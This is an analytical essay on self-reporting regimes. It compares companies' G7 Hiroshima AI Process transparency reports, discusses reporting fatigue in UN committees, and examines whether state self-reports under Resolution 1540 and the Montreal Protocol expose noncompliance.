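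Companies have done less to help people recognise AI-generated content. Most tell users when they are dealing with an AI system, through their terms of use or product design. Watermarks and cryptographic signatures, which can stay with a picture after someone copies it to another website, are harder to implement. The OECD found that larger firms were piloting them but adoption remained limited.

Disclosure also varies with a company's customers. Companies that sell to consumers often publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses tend to put similar information in contracts, which outsiders cannot read. According to Bogen and colleagues, telecommunications operators and IT service firms described ethics committees, legal reviews and security procedures they already had, but wrote little about risks specific to advanced AI.

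Many companies classify risks using existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act. Hersey (2025) identifies this emphasis on EU legislation as an emerging trend in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a comment piece for the regulatory news service MLex. The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of companies outside the EU to adopt European rules. The emphasis is interesting in responses to a G7 questionnaire, although a company that cites the AI Act may simply be describing something it has to do anyway.

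The OECD sometimes draws firmer conclusions than the reports support. In a press release, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, but the evidence is the developers' own description of those steps. In its summary, the OECD also describes investment in AI safety as "growing", but a single round of reports cannot show growth unless companies give figures for earlier years, and they gave few figures of any kind.

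### The same questions, answered twice

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and OpenAI's report both went online on 15 April 2025. The two companies build similar products, so their answers should be among the easiest to compare.

| Question in version 1 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How do you define or classify risks? (1a) | Describes the "High" and "Critical" levels, a separate scheme for business risks, and eight kinds of AI risk, including help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks | Refers to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub |
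| How do you test whether a system is ready to leave development? (1c) | Describes human and automated red teaming, including more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o, and work with the US and UK AI safety institutes | Refers to the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section of the hub |
| Do you use incident reports to identify risks? (1d) | Yes | Yes |
| When do you test in secure environments, if at all? (2c) | For "certain types of testing", particularly of unreleased models or with sensitive data | Refers to the "Security During External Testing" section of the hub |

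Anthropic refers readers to the Transparency Hub, part of its own website, in 36 of its 39 answers, and adds something of substance in only a few of those 36. Its report is 10 pages long and OpenAI's is 30, according to Bogen and colleagues. The OECD's questions take up much of Anthropic's 10 pages.

The hub may well contain as much detail as OpenAI's answers, so these two reports alone do not show that OpenAI tests its models more thoroughly. The companies' answers match only on the yes-or-no question about incident reports. Both said yes, which does not help a reader choose between them.

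Few of Anthropic's answers are self-contained, but its answer on staff training is, and it is brief yet specific enough to compare with other companies' answers. Anthropic reports that all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards, and that they learn about its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, during onboarding. If a competitor trained only its engineers, or trained people only once, a reader would easily see the difference.

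OpenAI's answers are much longer but often leave room for doubt. It says "certain types of testing" happen in secure environments but does not specify which, and other types presumably happen elsewhere. It writes that red-team assessments "may also be carried out periodically", which could mean a regular practice or only a possibility. Its tests can inform decisions on whether to release a model, but it gives no example of a test that delayed a release. Asked about metrics, it names several, such as how often its systems flag an output, but gives no values.

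A small firm may interpret the questions differently because it does a different kind of work. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, filed the shortest report of the first round, at nine pages. Bogen and colleagues found that it used the report to outline how it advises clients. OpenAI instead described tests on its own models, so a reader cannot tell from the two reports which company manages risk better.

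Other small developers wrote in detail about testing, where they were technically strong, and much less about governance. Some cited many standards, as if for an audit, to appear more mature than their size would suggest. Others mixed real information with advertising, which is understandable in a tiny firm that wants customers but makes a thin report harder to recognise.

### Why the answers are hard to compare

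First-round reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, with a median between 17 and 18. Microsoft's was the longest, but larger companies did not always write longer reports. MGOIT, with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22 pages, more than any of the nine Japanese organisations and nearly twice as many as the telecommunications giant NTT. TELUS Digital wrote 43 pages even though it marked several sections "not applicable". Page count is therefore a poor measure of how much a company does to manage AI risk.

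A bigger problem is that companies wrote about different things. Thirteen of the 24 organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the other ten took a mixed or different approach. One company might report that it tests all its products before release, while another describes months of expert testing on its best-known model. The second company may be much more careful, or it may test only that model thoroughly and release the rest after a quick check.

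Companies had asked the OECD for guidance on these choices. Several that the Tokyo researchers interviewed did not know whether to write about models or policies, or whether to write as a developer or a deployer. The researchers also found that companies had different audiences in mind: international bodies, governments, business partners, the general public and their own employees. A company trying to attract students looking for jobs will leave out details that a corporate customer's lawyers would want. Companies also use common terms such as "safety" and "robustness" in different senses, which can mislead readers. The researchers suggest that each company name its intended audience and that the OECD provide a shared glossary.

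The vagueness had one advantage. The Tokyo researchers note that a broad definition of "advanced AI systems" allowed companies to take part if they work with small language models or with systems that look up documents before they answer. These companies would have had little to report if the OECD had written its questions only for developers like OpenAI.

About a third of the organisations linked extensively to outside sources. Bogen and colleagues distinguish links that add detail to an answer from links that replace it, as Anthropic's references to its hub do. They found heavy linking mostly among larger firms, which already have many public documents, so the companies best able to give a detailed answer in the report often referred readers to other documents.

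Companies have a reasonable case for linking to a web page instead of answering in the report. A large developer makes similar disclosures under several schemes, and one well-kept page may be more accurate than several copies that staff forget to update. But the company can change or delete that page at any time, and next year's reader will not know what it contained when the company filed its report. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies answer within the report, even if they have to copy text from existing documents, and briefly explain any link they include. This would take a company very little work and would give readers a dated record.

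Another third or so referred back to their own earlier answers. When the OECD asked whether it uses outside experts and whether third parties can report problems to it, OpenAI pointed to its answer on testing. That answer covers the experts well but mentions only a bug bounty for outside reports. Another answer describes its reporting channels more fully. A researcher comparing companies on this question would have to read most of the section to find out what OpenAI does.

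Most organisations also did not distinguish practices they already had from ones they were planning or piloting. This may be the most serious obstacle to comparing reports, because a company that intends to set up an incident team next year can sound the same as one whose team has worked for three years. Few companies gave error rates or test results that would show how well their safeguards work.

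Part of the problem is how the questions were worded. Many asked "Does your organization do X?", which encouraged companies to confirm that they had a privacy policy without explaining how they keep personal details out of training data. Hersey also attributes part of the wide variation between reports to the unstructured questionnaire. Among other remedies, Bogen and colleagues proposed sample answers and more specific prompts, for example on whether safety teams are independent of product teams and who decides when a risk is high. They warn that too many such prompts could deter companies, especially small ones.

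### What a percentage shows and hides

The tick boxes in version 2.0 make it easier for the OECD to count practices. Its first detailed figures concern AI agents. Of the 26 organisations with agents, out of 31 in the October 2026 batch, the OECD found that:

- 20 (77 percent) report specific practices to identify risks from what agents can do;
- 16 (62 percent) describe how they deal with agents in risk management over a system's life;
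- 8 (31 percent) describe risk assessments that cover the whole system as well as the model.

A whole-system assessment covers the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can access, the other systems it connects to, and its intended task. This matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window may do damage once it can send emails or make payments. One of the organisations that assess more than the model, which has fewer than ten employees, checks which other tools each AI tool can reach and "what it could do without human action".

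These figures are an improvement on 2025. They show that six organisations with agents reported no specific way of identifying the risks, and that whole-system assessment is still a minority practice even among organisations that volunteered to report. Companies want to look good in public, so gaps in their own accounts deserve attention. A company can also use the figures to see whether it lags behind its peers without reading 31 reports.

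But the percentage doesn't show how thoroughly each company identifies agent risks. One company may have specialists attack every new agent for a month, while another has a manager fill in a short checklist, and each counts once among the 20. Companies also count equally regardless of their size or whether their agents are a few internal research assistants or features in thousands of product releases. If one large developer neglected the risks of its agents, far more people could suffer than if five small consultancies did, but the five would lower the percentage more.

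The figure of eight is also uncertain because the OECD counted organisations that described such an assessment. The true number could be higher if some of the other 18 carry one out but did not mention it, or lower if some of the eight described what they hope to do.

Comparing such percentages between years can be misleading. Fifteen of the 31 organisations had not reported in 2025, so if the share with a certain safeguard fell, the most likely explanation might be that different companies had reported. Counting only the 16 that reported in both years would solve this problem, but their answers might still not be comparable because the OECD also changed the questions.

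The OECD describes the new reports as evidence of how organisations put their commitments into practice, but the percentages show only how many organisations claim to do so in a particular way. They also cover only organisations that chose to report, so they do not show that 77 percent of all companies with AI agents have a method for identifying the risks. The share is probably lower among companies that did not report, since a company with nothing to describe has little reason to fill in the form.

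### The dispute over ranking

At the June 2025 meeting, the Tokyo researchers presented a draft system for scoring reports, and several participants objected strongly. They feared that simplistic rankings would distort incentives, discourage companies from taking part and lead companies to compete over how transparent they appeared. The OECD's summary describes the same objections and says participants thought a ranking could penalise honesty.

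Suppose a company admits that it tests some unreleased models on ordinary office computers, while a rival writes only that it follows best practice. If the scorer deducts points for the admission, the candid company will rank lower and have reason to write as vaguely as its rival next year. Since the framework is voluntary, the company could also stop reporting.

However, the OECD created the framework partly to make companies' measures comparable. Bogen and colleagues argue that early participants can gain a good reputation just by taking part, but that companies with strong practices need comparison to stand out. Some opponents of ranking may want to hide weak practices, but their argument about honesty could still be right.

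Some reporting companies also want to benefit from comparison. OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* presents the view of Salesforce, a large American software company that reported in both years. Transparency can give Salesforce an advantage only if customers compare it with its competitors. A company that welcomes this kind of competition cannot easily reject every method of comparing reports.

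Another article published by the OECD likens the reports to the standardised risk disclosures of large financial institutions. The reports are harder to compare than those disclosures, because banks calculate their figures by common rules, whereas AI companies mostly describe their procedures in their own words. If the reports were given overall scores, companies could earn a high score through good writing as much as through good risk management. Whoever designed the scoring would also have to decide how to weigh a strong incident procedure against a weak privacy policy, and whether a deployer should lose points for skipping questions about training data.

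The *Anthropic Transparency Report* by CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, shows that companies can be scored without penalising candour. It assesses Anthropic's disclosures one indicator at a time. For the methods Anthropic uses to acquire training data, it gives a score of 1 and quotes a passage from a system card listing the company's sources, including public web pages, outside suppliers and users who have opted in. A company earns the point by disclosing its methods, whether or not readers approve of them, so an embarrassing answer does not lower its score. Readers can also check the quoted passage.

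A score of this kind measures openness, and a very open company might still manage its risks badly. The scorers must also decide whether to count documents that a report links to. Anthropic would have scored poorly if they had counted only what it wrote in its 2025 Hiroshima report, but a score that includes linked documents no longer measures just the report.

The Tokyo researchers concluded that companies that report should be recognized for choosing openness, and that any evaluation should be qualitative and take account of a company's circumstances. They are right to reject a simple ranking, at least while companies describe such different things. But the objections are much weaker against showing several companies' answers to the same question side by side, without scores or ranks. A candid company would still look worse on some questions, but readers would also see how little a vaguer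 company had written.

The reports are public, so anyone can compare the answers of similar organisations, but the OECD does not make this easy. At the end of November 2026, readers could browse reports by keyword, country and reporting period. Bogen and colleagues had recommended filters for an organisation's size, for question topic, and for whether the organisation develops or deploys AI. These filters would let a hospital software firm compare its answers with those of similar firms instead of Microsoft's. The OECD could add the filters without judging anyone's answers.

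### What companies gain from writing a report

Preparing a report can benefit a company even if nobody compares the report with another. Several participants told the OECD that the work had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. Many of the companies the Tokyo researchers interviewed found the preparation as valuable as the published report. Bogen and colleagues add that preparing a report can help a company find gaps and bring scattered policies together. For example, a less experienced company might find that it has no procedure for handling incidents, and a large one might find that several departments have separate procedures.

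*Reporting Framework*, a page by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications that promotes the Hiroshima process, presents these benefits as a reason to value the framework beyond transparency. They are plausible, but the evidence comes from organisations that chose to report and may want to justify the time they spent. Bogen and colleagues asked respondents who had reported whether the process had encouraged changes to their organisation's policies, but published no count of the answers. Better communication between departments is also a modest result if the company's safeguards stay the same.

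The benefits must also depend on how a company fills in the form. An employee who answers almost every question by citing an existing web page has little reason to talk to other departments. Tick boxes could have a similar effect, because one person may be able to complete them alone. The OECD estimates that the whole questionnaire takes three to four hours, which is attractive to a busy company but leaves little time for engineers, lawyers and executives to find out what the others are doing.

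## Reporting fatigue: what it is, the evidence and the remedies

Reporting fatigue is a decline in the number, timeliness or quality of reports caused by the burden of repeated or overlapping requests. States and companies also fail to report, or submit nearly empty reports, because they lack the staff to write them, see no point in them, or have something to hide. Fatigue is a convenient explanation for a missing report because it shifts the blame to those requesting it.

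### How to tell fatigue from other causes

| Cause | Pattern to expect | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Good early reports, then fewer, later or thinner ones, especially from those who receive the most requests | Fewer or shorter requests |
| Incapacity | Missing or thin reports from the start, to most of the bodies that ask | Money, staff, help with drafting |
| Indifference | Reports that arrive when someone is watching or offers a reward, and lapse otherwise | Attention, contracts, public pressure |
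| Concealment | Full answers on most subjects and none on one, or reports that stop after a scandal | Evidence from outsiders |

The best test for reporting fatigue would follow the same reporters through several rounds of the same questionnaire. Suppose a ministry's responses shrink from 40 pages to 25 and then to 6, while the number of other questionnaires it receives doubles. Fatigue is then a good guess, and a better one if the responses grow longer again after two bodies merge their questions. Fatigue cannot explain why a ministry has never reported to any body.

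In practice, the causes overlap. An office with two lawyers falls behind on reports sooner than one with fifty, and a government that wants to withhold information can use overwork as an excuse.

### The Security Council's committees

By 2005 three Security Council committees were asking states for reports on related subjects: the 1540 Committee, the Counter-Terrorism Committee, and a committee on sanctions against Al-Qaida and the Taliban. Their requests overlapped most clearly on financing. In its *2016 Comprehensive Review* (2016), the 1540 Committee found that most states covered the financing of weapons of mass destruction with their general laws on terrorist financing, so a finance ministry could have to explain the same law to two committees.

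States owed these committees more than 100 reports at one point, according to UN News' *More than 100 reports due to UN anti-terror panels not yet submitted*. At the time, 67 states had yet to send a first report under Resolution 1540. Fatigue from reporting under that resolution could not explain their delay, though some may have been tired of reporting to the Counter-Terrorism Committee, which had been working through rounds of reports since 2001. Counting how many states answered each of those rounds would be a much better test of fatigue than counting late reports.

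In February 2015 the UN Security Council adopted a resolution against the illicit oil trade that funded terrorists and asked for reports on that too. Four months later, the chair of the sanctions committee called the level of reporting insufficient (UN Security Council, *Briefings by Chairs of subsidiary bodies of the Security Council*, 2015).

At first glance, the 1540 Committee's figures suggest reporting fatigue. States sent it 331 reports from 2004 to 2008, or about 66 a year, but only 12 in 2009 and 2010 combined. Of the 176 states that had reported by April 2016, 61 never sent a second report.

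Reporting then recovered, with states sending 84 reports from 2011 to 2015. Most of these must have been updates, because the number of states that had never reported fell only from 24 to 17 over roughly the same period. Reporting rose even though the Committee was asking for no less. The Council had extended the Committee's mandate by a decade, and the Committee had started to visit governments that invited it. If the burden of requests had caused the earlier drop, more contact should have reduced reporting further. It seems more likely that many governments had stopped thinking about Resolution 1540 until someone reminded them. Of the 17 states that had still not reported, 13 were in Africa, which suggests a lack of capacity more than fatigue.

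### The human rights backlog

The UN's human rights treaties provide better data. Nine treaties and two protocols require reports, so one government can owe reports under all eleven. Expert committees called treaty bodies review the reports. The figures below come from the United Nations' *Compliance by States parties with their reporting obligations* (2018) and a later edition in French, *Respect par les États parties de leurs obligations* (2024).

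| | End of 2017 | End of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue reports | 578 | 483 |
| of which first reports | 266 | 208 |
| of which later reports | 312 | 275 |
| States with at least one overdue report | 163 of 197 | 143 of 197 |

First reports made up 43 percent of the 2023 backlog. Belize, Grenada and Guinea-Bissau each owed seven. These are small or poor countries that joined treaties and never started reporting on them, so lack of capacity is again a more natural explanation than fatigue, although the reports they owed elsewhere probably added to the difficulty.

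Fatigue could explain more of the 275 later reports. Of the 34 states that were fully up to date at the end of 2017, 14 had fallen behind six years later, including Australia, Canada, Denmark, Germany and Italy. These governments had shown that they could report on time, and Germany still has the lawyers to do so. But the pandemic fell in the middle of this period, and another 34 states caught up, including Brazil, which went from seven overdue reports to none. If fatigue were generally growing, the number of states that were up to date should have fallen. It stayed between 25 and 37 from 2015 to 2022, then rose to 54 in 2023.

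How often governments are asked to report may matter too. In 2017, 41 percent of the parties to the convention against racial discrimination, which requires a report every two years, were late with a periodic report, compared with 24 percent for the convention on discrimination against women, which requires one every four years. The gap is consistent with frequent reporting wearing governments out. However, the racial discrimination committee lets states merge two reports into one, so a government that in practice reports every four years may count as late for part of that time.

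The treaty bodies also have trouble keeping up. The Geneva Academy's *Treaty Bodies, States and NGOs Discuss the Last Report* (2020) put the backlog at 183 submitted reports, or about 70 weeks of work. By 31 May 2024 the backlog had reached 493, according to the advocacy group International Service for Human Rights (ISHR, 2024). At the same pace, those reports would take about 190 weeks. The Human Rights Committee then had to cancel its autumn 2025 session because the UN was short of money, its rapporteur said in UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026).

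Afghanistan is an extreme case in a list by the racial discrimination committee, CERD (2025). It had a report due in 1986 and filed one in 2019, labelled as its second to sixteenth reports combined. The committee had still not considered it in September 2025. War explains much of Afghanistan's delay, but a government that waits six years for a reply has little reason to hurry with its next report. Reporting statistics would not distinguish that loss of interest from fatigue.

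### What a Hiroshima report costs a company

The OECD's estimate that a report takes three to four hours to complete is hard to reconcile with the length of the first-round reports. Microsoft would have had to write at least 15 pages an hour to finish its 60-page report in that time. Even a report of median length would have required more than four pages an hour, not counting review by lawyers or executives. The estimate is more plausible for someone who already has all the facts and mostly ticks boxes.

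The Brookings study describes a shortage of specialist staff in small firms. This is incapacity rather than fatigue, because it would be a problem even if the Hiroshima questionnaire were the only one firms were asked to answer. The pilot participants' complaints about repetitive questions and poorly matched voluntary schemes are closer to fatigue.

The largest developers have more reason to complain about overlapping rules. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect on 1 January 2027) and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all require plans and risk reports on models that a company uses internally, which it may do for weeks or months before any public release (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). The EU code is optional, but a developer that does not follow it has to show in some other way that it complies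 with the AI Act (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). These rules are aimed at companies that build powerful models, which also have the most lawyers to handle them. A ten-person firm that uses someone else's chatbot will mostly escape them.

Two rounds of Hiroshima reports are too few to show a trend. The organisations that did not renew in 2026 may have lost interest or may be late. Between the rounds, the OECD also replaced the questionnaire and the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect. If a company's second report is shorter than its first, that may only be because the new questionnaire had more tick-box questions. The OECD would need to keep the form stable for at least one more round, and preferably two, before anyone could compare the same companies' answers to look for fatigue.

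### How much of the work overlaps with EU rules

In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. Ségerie and Salter (2026) report in *Bridging frameworks* that 80 percent of the questions concern matters the EU rules cover, "with 58% of these having strong or partial alignment". On the natural reading, "these" are the overlapping questions, so about 46 percent of all the questions (0.80 × 0.58) have strong or partial alignment with the EU rules.

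The better guess is that 46 percent of all the questions align, but the share could be 58 percent, because it is not quite certain whether CeSIA's second figure is a percentage of the overlapping questions or of all of them. Version 2.0 has 31 numbered questions, and 80 percent of them is about 25. No whole number of questions is 58 percent of 25, but 18 is 58 percent of 31, so CeSIA might have meant 58 percent of all the questions. However, it may also have counted the 43 lettered follow-ups. In that case, 59 of the 74 items could overlap and 34 of those 59 could align, which fits both percentages and means that 46 percent of all the items align.

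On either figure, a company that has done its EU paperwork has a head start on roughly half of the questionnaire, though "partial" alignment could mean that it has to rewrite most of an answer. About a third of the questions (the other 34 percent, if the 46 percent figure is right) touch on a subject in the EU rules without aligning even partially, so a company might have a file on the subject and still not have what the OECD asks for. It has to start from scratch on the remaining fifth.

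### Filling in the form from existing material

The 1540 Committee's experts save governments work by filling in a matrix of each state's measures and asking officials to correct it. In the updates before the 2016 review, the experts relied increasingly on published official information instead of national reports. This can hide reporting fatigue, because a state's matrix may become fuller even after the state has stopped reporting. The Committee recorded 7 percent more measures worldwide in 2016 than in 2011, but some of that increase may reflect better searching by the experts rather than new laws. Pre-filling also loses whatever officials would have written unprompted, and officials who only approve someone else's list learn less about their own country's controls.

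The OECD could pre-fill a company's form with last year's answers, but a busy employee might approve them all without checking. Marking which answers the company had changed, and when, would at least let readers see how much of the report was new.

Reusing evidence from other reports has a different drawback. Ségerie and Salter point out that Hiroshima reports are public, unlike much of what companies prepare under the EU regime. A company that gives regulators a detailed account of how it protects its models therefore has to edit that account before using it in a Hiroshima report. The edited version may still be more accurate than a text written from memory for the OECD.

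A common template goes further by letting an author write one report for several readers. Governments already do something similar for human rights, submitting a "common core document" with background on the country that every treaty body can use. States submitted 11 of these in 2023, alongside 97 individual reports, so the common document has supplemented those reports without replacing them. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a single standard for internal-use reports under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. They reserve some details, such as indicators of threats from a company's own staff, mainly for confidential submission to regulators. A shared template will tend to drop questions that only one body wants answered, so the body most concerned with biological weapons, for example, may still have to send a second questionnaire.

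### Asking less, or less often

The OECD now recommends asking fewer questions of companies that only deploy AI. Leaving out the other questions usually loses little information, since a shop, for example, knows nothing about how its chatbot was trained. But readers won't learn whether a hospital asked its supplier where the training data came from, which a careful hospital might well do.

Under the "simplified reporting procedure", some treaty bodies send each government a tailored list of questions, and the answers become the report. The Human Rights Committee made this its default in 2019, and the Committee on the Rights of the Child followed in January 2024. A government no longer has to describe its whole legal system, but a committee may miss problems it did not know to ask about.

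The simplified procedure moves part of the burden from governments to the UN, whose committees have to write the questions. ISHR's *At a Crossroads* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and other groups, warns that committees have started to opt out of the procedure, reportedly for lack of resources. Moving work to the UN is a poor solution when the UN can't fund it. The OECD avoids this problem by giving the same recommendations to every company with the same role.

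Longer intervals are the simplest remedy. The Human Rights Committee used to ask for reports every three to seven years and now plans on every eight, although the UN has not funded the full review schedule. Fewer reports fall due under a longer cycle, so the backlog can shrink even if governments report no more reliably. But the information also goes out of date. That may be tolerable in a report on a constitution, but a company on an eight-year cycle that reported in 2018 would not report on ChatGPT, released in 2022, until 2026. The Hiroshima framework's yearly interval is already long for an industry that changes this fast. A better compromise, with very little loss of information, would be a full report every two years and a short list of changes in between. The company would have to write "no change" on the list if nothing had happened.

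### Helping with the writing

Help with drafting is the right remedy when a state lacks the capacity to report. By 2016 the 1540 Committee had made 21 visits to states that invited it, and some of these led directly to a national report. According to UN Press, its experts and those of the sanctions committee joined the Counter-Terrorism Committee on visits to Kazakhstan and Tajikistan so that governments would not have to host three delegations. A shared visit presumably leaves less time for each subject.

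Outside help may make a government's report clearer and more complete. But the report is then weaker evidence that officials understand their own laws, and the government may never submit another if the helpers don't return. Drafting help also does nothing when a government is able to report but unwilling to.

In March 2026 the UN's committee on disability rights tried rewarding states for their effort. It began scheduling a meeting as soon as a least developed country or small island state files its first report, as an official explained at the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026). The committee probably gives up some written preparation, but a government that gets a prompt reply may be more willing to report again.

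### Would one shared report reduce the burden?

Paula Goldman of Salesforce argues on the OECD's blog that the main burden comes from governments defining risk and transparency differently, which creates "compliance headaches" for companies that operate in many countries. She sees a common framework and language as the answer. Salesforce contributed to version 2.0, which gives her view some weight. The company could also save work by sending customers a public report instead of answering each one's questions separately.

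The weakness in her argument is that a shared report reduces the burden only if other bodies accept it in place of the reports they require. Ségerie and Salter, who also favour the Hiroshima framework, say it complements EU regulation and does not replace it. A developer covered by the AI Act that files a Hiroshima report still has to do everything the EU requires, so it has one more report to write, even if it can copy half of it. A common questionnaire also would not make California, New York and the EU agree on what counts as a serious risk.

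Goldman could be right in the longer run. If regulators accepted the Hiroshima answers as the public part of their own reports and asked separately only for what is confidential or specific to their law, companies would write less and readers would have fewer versions to reconcile. But regulators would have good reason to hesitate while nobody checks the substance of those answers. Until they agree, companies that can copy from an existing EU file will save the most work, and the tick boxes will reduce the work for small firms outside the EU rules.

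## Whether state self-reports reveal noncompliance

Nearly every government has told the 1540 Committee at least once how it keeps weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that any government would report its own wrongdoing. The argument runs as follows:

1. A government that deliberately breaks a rule gains by hiding the breach.
2. The government decides what its report contains.
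3. The body that receives the report cannot check it.
4. Therefore, the report will not disclose a deliberate breach.

The argument is strong when all three premises are true, but often at least one is false. The conclusion also covers only deliberate breaches, and a government may openly report a failure it did not intend. Even a dishonest report can help expose a breach if someone finds evidence that contradicts it.

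### Testing the premises

The first premise depends on how violators are treated when they report themselves. Creamer and Simmons note that the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission encourages companies to report their possible violations and has closed many of these cases without sanctions. They also cite the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who showed that such leniency can work if violators expect harsher treatment if someone else discovers the breach.

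If the fine for a breach is $100,000 and inspectors discover one breach in ten, hiding a breach costs a company $10,000 on average. A company that cares only about money will then confess only if the fine for a confessed breach is below $10,000. The fine must be lower still if confessing also means giving up a profitable practice.

The 1540 Committee cannot offer this kind of bargain because it does not investigate or punish states. A government that secretly helps a terrorist group get a chemical weapon has almost nothing to fear from the Committee if it stays silent, but much to fear from other governments if it confesses. The first premise is therefore very plausible for deliberate breaches of Resolution 1540.

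Concealment is much less plausible when a government has failed to pass a law because it has too few lawyers. The government gains nothing from the gap and may have to describe it to get help. If it wants money or training, it even has reason to exaggerate its needs. Some governments may stay quiet out of pride, and others may not know which laws they lack, but there is no general reason to expect states to hide such failures.

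The second premise fits some reporting systems better than others. The 1540 Committee lets states choose the content of their national reports, so a government can leave out an awkward subject without anyone noticing. If a treaty instead requires a country to report how many tonnes of a chemical it imported last year, others will notice a missing figure and may be able to disprove a false one.

The third premise is true of the 1540 Committee but not of every body that receives self-reports. Some bodies have inspectors, and others hear from scientists, defectors or local campaigners who know things the government left out of its report.

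### What researchers learned from the 1540 data

The most detailed test of what the 1540 data can show concerns laws that apply abroad, which let a government prosecute its citizens for what they do in other countries. These laws matter because a smuggling network can work across several countries, as the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear network did. *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540* (Gibson and Shirazyan, 2012) examined the matrices of 179 states and found evidence of such laws for 51, or 28 percent. Of these, 50 had them for chemical weapons, 44 for biological weapons and 43 for nuclear weapons.

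These figures do not show that the other 128 states were breaking the rules. The Security Council required "appropriate effective" laws but did not say whether they had to cover crimes committed abroad. Some of the 128 may also have had laws covering those crimes but not reported them.

Gibson and Shirazyan then looked more closely at 36 of the 51 states, reading their national reports and the laws cited in them. All 36 could apply their laws to their own nationals abroad. Switzerland, for example, could imprison a Swiss citizen or resident for up to ten years for helping to develop a biological weapon in another country, provided the act also violated a treaty Switzerland had joined. Fewer than half could also prosecute a foreigner whose actions abroad threatened their security.

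The researchers also found errors in the matrix. In a couple of cases, the law listed was out of date or did not apply abroad. Neither of the two laws listed for South Africa dealt with weapons of mass destruction or crimes committed abroad. Links in the Committee's legislative database often did not work, so the researchers searched for the laws on Google and sometimes relied on machine translation.

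An error of this kind does not prove noncompliance. When a cited law turned out to be irrelevant, Gibson and Shirazyan searched the country's penal code for another legal basis, and a government could do the same if challenged. The error does show that outsiders can learn something by reading the laws cited in the matrix, which the Committee says is not a measure of compliance. *UNSCR 1540* (Viski, 2018) also reviews the matrix data to describe how states carry out the resolution worldwide. Any such overview depends on the accuracy of the entries, so it is better at showing broad trends than at identifying a particular state's breach.

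The broad trends fit the idea that many gaps result from incapacity. Román Oyarzun Marchesi, who chaired the Committee in 2015 and 2016, wrote in the Center for International Trade & Security's *1540 Compass* (2016) that implementation tended to be weak in regions where national development was weak. It also differed between nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which he suspected was partly because more help was available for some than for others. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long-standing assistance programmes, the chemical weapons organisation has fewer resources, and no comparable body exists for biology.

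The gaps closely follow the supply of technical assistance, which would be odd if governments left them mainly because they wanted to help terrorists. Oyarzun also pointed out that some gaps are not failures, since a country with no nuclear material has nothing to guard. He thought the matrix should better reflect such differences. He made no such exception for the criminal laws in paragraph 2, which every state can adopt.

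Even a perfect record of the world's laws would reveal little about enforcement, which Gibson and Shirazyan excluded from their study. A ban on exporting dangerous pathogens has little effect if customs officers never inspect parcels. To judge whether a government enforces the ban, a reader would need to know how many licences officials refused, how many shipments they stopped, and how many people prosecutors charged. Even these figures can be misleading, because a country may have no prosecutions either because it has no smugglers or because it isn't looking for them.

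Gibson and Shirazyan mention that the United States has often taken action against foreigners who broke its rules on re-exporting American goods. These actions are much better evidence of enforcement than the text of the rules. A government could include such cases in its national report, but it would have no reason to include the violations it ignored.

### Ozone: the excess Libya reported and the emissions nobody did

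States sometimes report their own breaches, as they have under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Each party must send the treaty's secretariat annual figures for its production, imports and exports of ozone-depleting chemicals. The secretariat compares the figures with the party's limits and passes apparent breaches to a committee of ten parties.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol found Libya in noncompliance on the basis of its own figures. Libya reported using about 985 tonnes of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and foams, in 2001, when its limit was about 717 tonnes a year. These tonnages are weighted by how much damage each chemical does to the ozone layer. In 2003 the parties recorded Libya's plan to cut consumption to 710 tonnes that year and to zero by 2010.

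Russia went further. In May 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in warning the parties that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFC use. The parties treated this as a case of noncompliance and asked for more information, and international donors later helped pay to close Russia's CFC factories. Russia had little to gain from silence, because it needed the money and its factories were too large to hide.

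These cases show that states sometimes report their own noncompliance, but they are not clear examples of deliberate breaches. Russia's economy had collapsed, and Libya was a developing country with many old refrigerators. Both could also expect more patience from the other parties if they admitted the problem.

Self-reporting has also failed badly under the same treaty. In May 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual global emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25 percent, since 2012. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The researchers measured the gas at remote stations around the world and concluded that leaks from old foam and refrigerators were unlikely to explain the increase and that someone was probably making more.

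The global measurements could not show who was responsible for the increase in emissions. A year later, Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace part of the increase to eastern China, where annual emissions were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Much of the rest remained unexplained, partly because many regions had no suitable stations nearby.

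China's reports were wrong, but this does not prove that the government lied. The Chinese authorities said they had found and closed some illegal plants, whose owners had strong reasons to hide them from officials. A ministry can report false figures because a factory has deceived it. The sceptical argument does not account for this, because it treats the violator and the reporter as the same party.

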